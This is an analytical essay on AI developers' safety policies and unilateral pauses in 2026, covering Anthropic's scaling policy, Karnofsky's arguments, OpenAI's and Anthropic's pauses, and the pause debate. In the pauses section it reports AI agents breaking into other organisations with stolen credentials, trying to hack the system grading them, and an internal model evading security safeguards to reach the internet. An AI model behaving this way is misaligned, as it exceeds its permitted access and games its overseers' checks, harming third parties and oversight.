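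The most advanced threshold concerns AI that automates research. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends internal controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. Its own plans include doing ambitious security research, keeping records of all critical development work and having AI check them for problems, and regularly studying how its Claude models behave. It says it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

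The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, and not as hard commitments. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one merely because it has failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had launched the security research and completed an internal study of its rules on keeping data, which were two of the first goals.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, along with internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Outside review is required only if a model reaches the most advanced threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need.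 But since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to demand a review in other cases.

In some of these reports, Anthropic may argue from what it calls marginal risk, saying that its systems add relatively little to dangers that other companies' systems create anyway. Suppose five developers each build a system with a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is about 18.5 per cent, and it would fall only to about 15 per cent if one developer withdrew. Each can truthfully report that it adds only 3.4 percentage points, but if all five treat that as a reason to continue, none withdraws and the total risk stays at about 18.5 per cent.

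Anthropic has put some limits on the argument. If it thinks the risk from the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total is small.

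This preserves some of the candour that METR wanted. But METR's clause would have required a company to declare its own work unsafe and exhaust the alternatives before going ahead. Version 3 requires Anthropic to describe its advocacy, but not to exhaust the alternatives first.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3 lists three situations in which competitors' conduct triggers a commitment. In the first two, "highly capable" means that a model has reached the threshold for automated research.

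| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
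| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments would make the November company wait. It has close rivals, so it isn't clearly in the lead. It also expects some of them to be careless, and one careless competitor near the threshold is enough to rule out the second situation. A clear lead will be rare too if the leading companies are as close as Amodei estimates.

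The threshold is high, and Anthropic has raised it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress compared with what people would have achieved without it. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If AI doubled researchers' output while other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall pace unchanged, the company would no longer count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic explains that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady pace doesn't suggest that. But the change also delays when the first two commitments could apply.

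If every developer adopted this appendix, all of them could comply without slowing down. Suppose two companies are level and both have weak safeguards. Neither has to delay, because neither has a clear lead or can have strong evidence that the other is safe. They resemble Slice and Patch, who could each promise to operate if the other did, and keep that promise while both went golfing. Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism. He describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He was reluctant to make stronger promises that depended on knowing how safe competitors' models are, because Anthropic often can't tell, especially when the models are in internal use.

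The appendix doesn't prevent Anthropic from pausing in other situations. Some readers found this unclear, so the company explained in April 2026 that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, and that this had been true under version 3.0 too. Under the current text, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for rivals to do the same. But a company can pause without a policy, and the clarification gives outsiders no assurance about when Anthropic will.

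### Karnofsky's case and the "grey zone"

In Karnofsky's view, the pledge was doing harm before anyone had paused, so an exception that Anthropic could use later didn't solve the problem.

He had wanted such policies to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He thinks the policy did help make work on safeguards more urgent, because it got many departments to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. A commenter on his post who had broken through the filters on biological weapons estimated that doing so took about 40 hours of work, and said Anthropic then fixed the weakness.

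The urgency that had produced the earlier safeguards disappeared at the next level. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models from government-backed thieves by then, unless the company paused, possibly for years, or focused on security so heavily that the effect was much the same. Staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope the capabilities took longer to arrive.

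The pledge also put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they decided that a model had crossed the line, Anthropic would have to stop or slow down, which would badly hurt the company and, in Karnofsky's opinion, do little good for the public. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure himself. Karnofsky wanted the policy changed, though as an insider he was also well placed to notice such pressure. Some of it remains under the new policy, because deciding that a model is "highly capable" can still lead to a delay or an outside review, so staff will have some reason to avoid that decision.

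Karnofsky's other main argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", the gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after much work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

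METR's clause assumed that a developer would know when its work had become unsafe and could then raise the alarm. If Karnofsky is right, a company may spend years unable to say honestly whether it is safe. The old pledge would have required a pause near the start of that period, when there would be the least evidence to persuade others to pause too. He expects such a pause would make Anthropic look deluded, encourage its competitors and probably help them raise money and recruit. He adds that governments listen more to calls for a slowdown from a company that is winning.

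The biological example is good evidence that the grey zone exists and can last. It is weaker evidence of how rivals or governments would respond to a pause. Karnofsky says some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. The existence of a grey zone also leaves open who has to prove what while the evidence is unclear.

He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, even for reasons other than its consequences, and has written a private document about what those circumstances might be. But he objects to promising one in advance, because whether it would work depends on the political situation and on what evidence the company could show, and he doesn't trust himself to specify those conditions now.

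Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the change. Karnofsky says openly that Anthropic should balance safety against business needs, because a company that gave those needs almost no weight would stop being competitive, and other developers wouldn't copy its methods. He may be right, but a company that cared only about revenue could give the same explanation. Outsiders could learn more from whether Anthropic accepts costs that don't set back its work on new models, such as a fixed minimum budget for safety.

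### Promises that people relied on

Some critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic presented the old one. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, says in the discussion under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He says they also told him at several events that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He thought such protection was unachievable and expected the company to change the policy when the time came.

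Habryka thinks people outside Anthropic made worse decisions as a result. Some told him that American developers had to beat China to powerful AI. When he replied that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. Another participant, who had discussed the highest levels of AI security with funders and policy researchers, couldn't remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's policy. Both accounts are anecdotal, so it is hard to say how many people relied on the pledge, though doing so would have been understandable.

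Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka had cited, replied that he had been answering the complaint that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He said that the text did make this clear, and that he hadn't been discussing whether the text might change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a user it will never share private messages, then amends its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Even if Hubinger's account of the exchange is accurate, someone who asks whether a company is committed to pausing usually wants to know what it will do, not only what its current policy requires.

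Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company is responsible for this impression. His own writing had discussed escape clauses and presented the policies mainly as a route to regulation, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky personally had been consistent. Karnofsky also denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. He would rather people judged each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

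But a change should also be judged by how it affects whether anyone believes the next commitment. This matters more now that Anthropic's promises are conditional, because a rival considering whether to slow down needs to believe that Anthropic would match it, and Anthropic could revise the commitments in the appendix as it revised the pledge.

### Three options and a lower starting point

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3 but later viewed it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, but it would be tempted to claim that its share of the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and add other safeguards. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't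 keep.

The comparison is fair to Anthropic if a pause was never likely, as they had already believed. But the temptation they see in the second option remains in the third, because Anthropic can also cite its small share of the risk in a Risk Report. It now has to make that argument more openly, but it has the same reason to make it. Anthropic also had options between the second and the third. It could have given up only the security targets it thought impossible, or kept the pledge and adopted METR's requirement to declare its work unsafe before using the exception. Karnofsky considered drafting the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He decided against it, partly because staff would have had two incompatible sets of goals and partly because he doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone.

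Williams and Freund also note that the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards but could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it makes weaker commitments and promises more only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. The two policies require much the same thing if Anthropic knows that its competitors are careful, and both let it do less if a close competitor is careless. But if Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are, the old policy required the stronger safeguards and the new one doesn't. This may be the usual case, since companies know little about one another's unreleased models.

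Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections stay in place, so it gave up only promises about the future. Williams and Freund still see a drawback, because breaking the pledge would have attracted far more public attention than a Risk Report that admits to a high risk and defends going ahead. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks might copy the weaker commitments without the reports and roadmaps. Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy anyway, so admitting this does little harm. He hopes that good reports from Anthropic will put pressure on the other companies to match them.

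Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on what its rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest that it set minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its Roadmap, and require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would give competitors much advantage. Williams and Freund also think the company should have been pressing harder for regulation, since by its own argument only rules that bind everyone can solve the problem. Amodei later called for a legal speed limit, which is closer to what that argument requires.

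## The pauses of 2026 and what rivals did

Anthropic predicted in its policy that a developer pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals, but offered no data. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, both paused some of their work. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of the prediction, but not a very good one, because most were short, several followed accidents, and both companies kept selling their existing models.

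### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, an AI startup, during a July test of their hacking skills. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered only training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, but the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

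OpenAI paused more of its work in September. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

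Anthropic disclosed its own accidents on 30 July, when it said a review of 141,000 test runs had found Claude breaking into three organisations. At the end of August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

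The postponement of pretraining from November to January is different because no accident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The extra time is for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. Before the latest transfer of more than 100 employees, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports that the company had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

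| Pause | What stopped | Length, or condition for ending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards |
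| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date announced |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, longer if safety progress is inadequate |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of some new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the middle of the period when it says it was holding back its next training run. A Washington Post report, mentioned in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, noted that both companies kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace. This may be consistent with a slower pace, since a company can reasonably sell a model it has finished testing while delaying a stronger one. But the continued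 releases meant that customers had little reason to leave.

Outsiders also have to take the length of the delay on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, is some evidence that the delay is real. It said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have had legal consequences, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. The prospectus is consistent with a delay of six weeks, but outsiders still can't check what the company would otherwise have done.

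### Amodei's two essays

In September, between Anthropic's summer halts and its announcement of the November delay, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

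By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. He did not mean an end to training. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
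- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other people.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought researchers could do little with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In the race model, this means that a pause now makes a developer's own system much safer than a pause in 2023 would have. If he is right, a developer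 can justify losing more of its lead. But he was talking about a year or two for the whole industry, and a company that pauses alone for six weeks can't expect nearly as much benefit.

The second essay, published on 30 November, announced the pretraining delay and set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model internally, and accept outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and block models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Regulators could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards this framework.

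One of those measures is Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors, though researchers can use the model for safety work immediately. Under the law Amodei wants, every frontier company would wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, and a qualified agency could extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of the essay.

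That difference is easy to defend, since a company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. It also shows roughly how much of this kind of restraint Anthropic is willing to attempt alone. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. This seems to be a weakness because, for instance, a better way to monitor a model during training may also make training more efficient.

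Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading developers are close together. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the six- to twelve-month lead he thinks American models have over Chinese ones. These percentages apply only if a six-week delay in pretraining sets the whole company back six weeks. The setback is probably shorter, because other research continued and the engineers may start in January with a better design.

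On the other hand, a week's delay may now lose a developer more progress than it once did. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. If pretraining contributed in proportion, a six-week delay would lose as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

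In the second essay, Amodei also explains why he expects restraint to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. If so, a developer that holds back may attract some of the engineers whom a pause is supposed to drive away, and rivals may become more careful to compete for them. Amodei admits that the process works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, which concerns practices in general, not pauses specifically.

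### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

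Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). They wanted shared standards so that progress could continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (Mint, *People must remain in control of future*).

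This is testimony from a second company that pausing alone is expensive, and it deserves some weight because OpenAI had recently tried it. But a cost to OpenAI doesn't mean its rivals gained capability. Engineers without their strongest tools, late products and idle chips would all cost OpenAI money even if no competitor moved faster. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, and it benefits if people believe its caution was expensive.

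In September Altman had focused more on what companies could do without an agreement. OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a written argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He wrote that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. By November he and Brockman were asking for common rules as well. The two positions are compatible, since a company can accept the burden of acting first while trying to get others to share it.

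OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations, and has promised to publish its own results over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. A common measure would help people estimate capability leakage, which has no agreed unit, and Amodei welcomed the idea.

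OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them on internal code. A rival that used a pause to improve its post-training might make its models much more capable with little change in their perplexity.

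Amodei wants a law, whereas Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between companies. They don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Both promises apply whatever rivals do, but each company would judge for itself whether it can stay in control.

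### Endorsements, pledges and new models

Rivals at first responded warmly to Amodei's September essay. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

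Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one company showing restraint after a rival did. It fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, but OpenAI might have made the pledge without Anthropic's example. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and his company had to answer for the Hugging Face attack. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. Even so, thezvi argues that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

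Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. In effect, he was defending unilateral restraint without a common pace. After the second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it. He also thought established companies would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers.

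Governments were less receptive than the companies. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei had combined his call for coordination with support for restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese reaction is therefore hardly surprising, and it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American pause without such restrictions. Several American companies, including Anthropic, later signed an agreement with Trump to police themselves.

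Google is the rival that most appears to have taken advantage. Between mid-October and 18 November it released four models in its Gemini 4 series. Google says the last one, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of how well AI agents write software. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker reports that, to critics of Amodei's essay, Google seemed to be accelerating while Anthropic asked the government to slow everyone down.

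### Did capability leak?

Google probably did not build these models in response to Anthropic's delay. The series began before Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay on 26 October. Even Neon came out only 23 days after the disclosure, and pretraining alone takes weeks or months. Google could have brought a launch forward or put more computing power into final tuning, but the model must already have been well advanced. OpenAI's pauses in August and September left more time for a response, though probably not enough for Google to plan and train a new series.

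The delay to Anthropic's next model could not have driven customers away by November, because that model wouldn't have been on sale yet even if pretraining had started on time. An Anthropic model overtook one of Google's in the rankings that month, but November's rankings mostly reflect training decisions made earlier in the year. Any loss of position from the delay should become visible in 2027.

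The withheld releases could have had a quicker effect, since a customer waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra might have signed with Google instead. But spending figures from the day or week after a launch would be weak evidence of this, because customers try new models whether or not a competitor has paused. Many also use several suppliers, so a jump in spending on Neon might not reduce spending on other models.

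Amodei's remark about Mythos is more useful, since that model was held back for about four months, but it still doesn't establish leakage. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its rival and stops for six weeks. If the rival carries on as before, the lead falls to six weeks, and capability leakage is zero because the pause didn't change what the rival did. If the lead falls to one month, the rival has gained about two extra weeks, and the leakage rate is about a third. If it falls only to two months, the rival has slowed down, perhaps because it had less to copy, and leakage is negative. A company that reports losing half its lead may therefore be describing a pause with no leakage. The lost lead would still matter if finishing first decided the outcome.

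Working out the rate requires knowing what the rival would have done without the pause, and there is no good comparison in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within a few months of each other. Google and Meta also reported that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, so they had their own reasons for caution. All the leading developers faced the same public alarm, which left no similar group of unaffected companies to compare them with. If Google had slowed down in October, it would have been just as hard to tell whether Anthropic's example or Google's own accidents had caused it.

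The effects of pauses that followed accidents are also hard to measure. If OpenAI had kept training in September, it might have faced another break-in, lawsuits or government intervention, so estimates of what it lost by pausing should not assume that it would otherwise have progressed at full speed. Rivals learned about the accident and the pause at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one they reacted to. Anthropic's November delay is easier to interpret because no incident prompted it, but it is also the most recent, so there has been less time to see how rivals respond.

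Even with a good estimate of leakage, we could say little about harm without some idea of how much more dangerous capability is in a rival's hands. The accidents don't show how much more dangerous it is. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had models break into other organisations, but a company that runs more tests or looks harder at the results will find more break-ins. Anthropic reported its cases after a large internal review, while Google disclosed three from May only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. That difference may reflect how open each company is, but it doesn't show whose next model is safer.

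Anthropic's share price is also a poor guide to what the delay cost. The company began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose 15.9 per cent. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not regard six weeks as a cost, though it adds that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus a month earlier and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors.

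The listing doesn't show why Anthropic delayed. A company selling shares has reason to look both responsible and fast, and Anthropic decided on the delay before it listed. But public shareholders may make the next delay harder, because they will be able to compare its cost with quarterly results.

Better evidence is possible, and the companies already have much of it. The most useful would be rivals' training schedules from before and after they learned of a pause, including when they started each run, bought chips and changed a launch. If Google's schedule for early 2027 stayed the same after 26 October, that would be fairly strong evidence against leakage through faster training. Embedded evaluators could record these dates in confidence and publish only whether the schedules had changed. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data suggests that companies will sometimes allow this, but evaluators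 would need access to the rivals as well as the company that paused.

To find out whether customers moved, researchers would need data on the same firms' spending over several months. They could compare firms that had planned to use a withheld model with similar firms that hadn't. Records of where departing engineers went would show whether a pause had driven them to a competitor. Testing each company's models on the same unpublished tasks before and after a pause would show whether extra customers and staff had led to more capable models. Researchers would also have to record what rivals spent on safeguards, since a rival that gained customers and used the extra revenue to protect its models might have become less dangerous.

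Even then, one pause will probably not be enough. If launch dates usually slip by a month or two, nobody could detect a two-week acceleration from a single launch. Several pauses of different lengths, announced at different times and for different reasons, would make the effect easier to separate from the usual delays. Companies could help by recording in advance when they intend to start and finish each training run, so that outsiders can later tell how long a pause lasted.

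## The dispute over pausing alone

The pauses of 2026 have provided little evidence, so people who disagree about pausing alone still have to rely mainly on argument. They did the same in 2023, when the usual question was whether the whole world should pause.

### The debate in 2023

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause for two reasons. She thought that governments were unlikely to establish a global pause that achieved what its supporters wanted, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

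*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* also predicted that alignment research would suffer, because it is almost inseparable from capabilities research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, according to the paper, alignment researchers had no general AI system to study and relied on theory, philosophy and toy experiments. But a developer that pauses now keeps its models and can continue studying them. The point about inseparability is more convincing, since a company that stops capabilities research still has to decide which experiments count as capabilities research.

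Some critics of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* also had doubts about pausing alone. One commenter said the essay attacked a straw man, but thought that a halt by one company or country would lack credibility without assurances and would favour the least responsible developers. The campaign group PauseAI called for an international pause rather than for companies to stop on their own.

Holden Karnofsky took a similar position in *We're not ready*. He thought there was a more than 10 per cent risk that AI would transform the world within a few years, and that adequate protection couldn't be ready in that time. He would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause, but was less sure that a "partial pause" would be good. His later defence of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is consistent with that doubt.

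GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a way for one company's pause to start others:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses certain work.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too.
4. They study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

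In its simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Its advantage is that a failed test starts the pause, so nobody has to guess whether a rival has good intentions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work after their models broke into other organisations, much as the second step requires, but the other developers did not all halt.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

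Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, once made fun of people who couldn't tell a mutual pause from a unilateral one. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a verified agreement with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause unilaterally. The supporter agrees that a unilateral pause wouldn't work. By autumn 2026, however, some people were asking companies to stop alone, and Alexander wrote *Against SURA* to oppose them.

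Scott Alexander defines SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") as the idea that stopping alone and raising awareness is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On this view, companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries race on.

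As Zvi reconstructs it, Alexander's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. A global pause would be best, and people should work for it. Alexander calls this Plan A.
2. Plan A will probably fail. Much of the chance of a good outcome therefore lies in what he calls Plan C, where development continues and the careful companies handle it well.
3. Plan C works better if people who care about alignment are running and staffing the leading companies.
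4. If those companies stop and those people quit, Plan C is much less likely to work.
5. So people should support Plan A without demanding that careful companies and employees stop alone.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described Plan C in more detail in his reply to Alexander, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his account, the careful companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

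Alexander does want the leading companies to pause, but late and together. They would have to stop when they are closest to their goal, and he accepts that they might fail to agree. A pause that late may also do more harm than good, as in the earlier simulation of a single developer's timing.

Plan C also assumes that it matters who is ahead. A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong post, doubted this. If solving alignment only takes setting a clever enough AI to work on it, whoever leads will do that, since nobody wants to lose control of their own system. If alignment is extremely hard, every company will fail, so it makes no difference which one leads. Plan C therefore depends on a middle case, in which a careless company would fail at alignment but a careful one would succeed with a few extra months. That case is quite possible, but Alexander's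 argument requires it to be fairly likely.

In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent and thought a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

Their disagreement affects whether a campaign for lone pauses makes sense. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would leave a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the risk without one is 25 per cent. The overall risk is then 23 per cent. If a campaign for careful companies to stop raises the chance of a global pause to 15 per cent, but adds 2 percentage points to the risk without one, the overall risk rises to 23.7 per cent. If the risk without a global pause had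 started at 50 per cent, the same campaign would have lowered the overall risk from 45.5 to 45 per cent. People who expect Plan C to fail therefore have more reason to accept the damage the campaign would do to it.

Zvi agrees that the world should pursue both plans, but he doubts that every individual needs to. He thinks moderate calls to stop would probably help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

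### Irving's version of a pause

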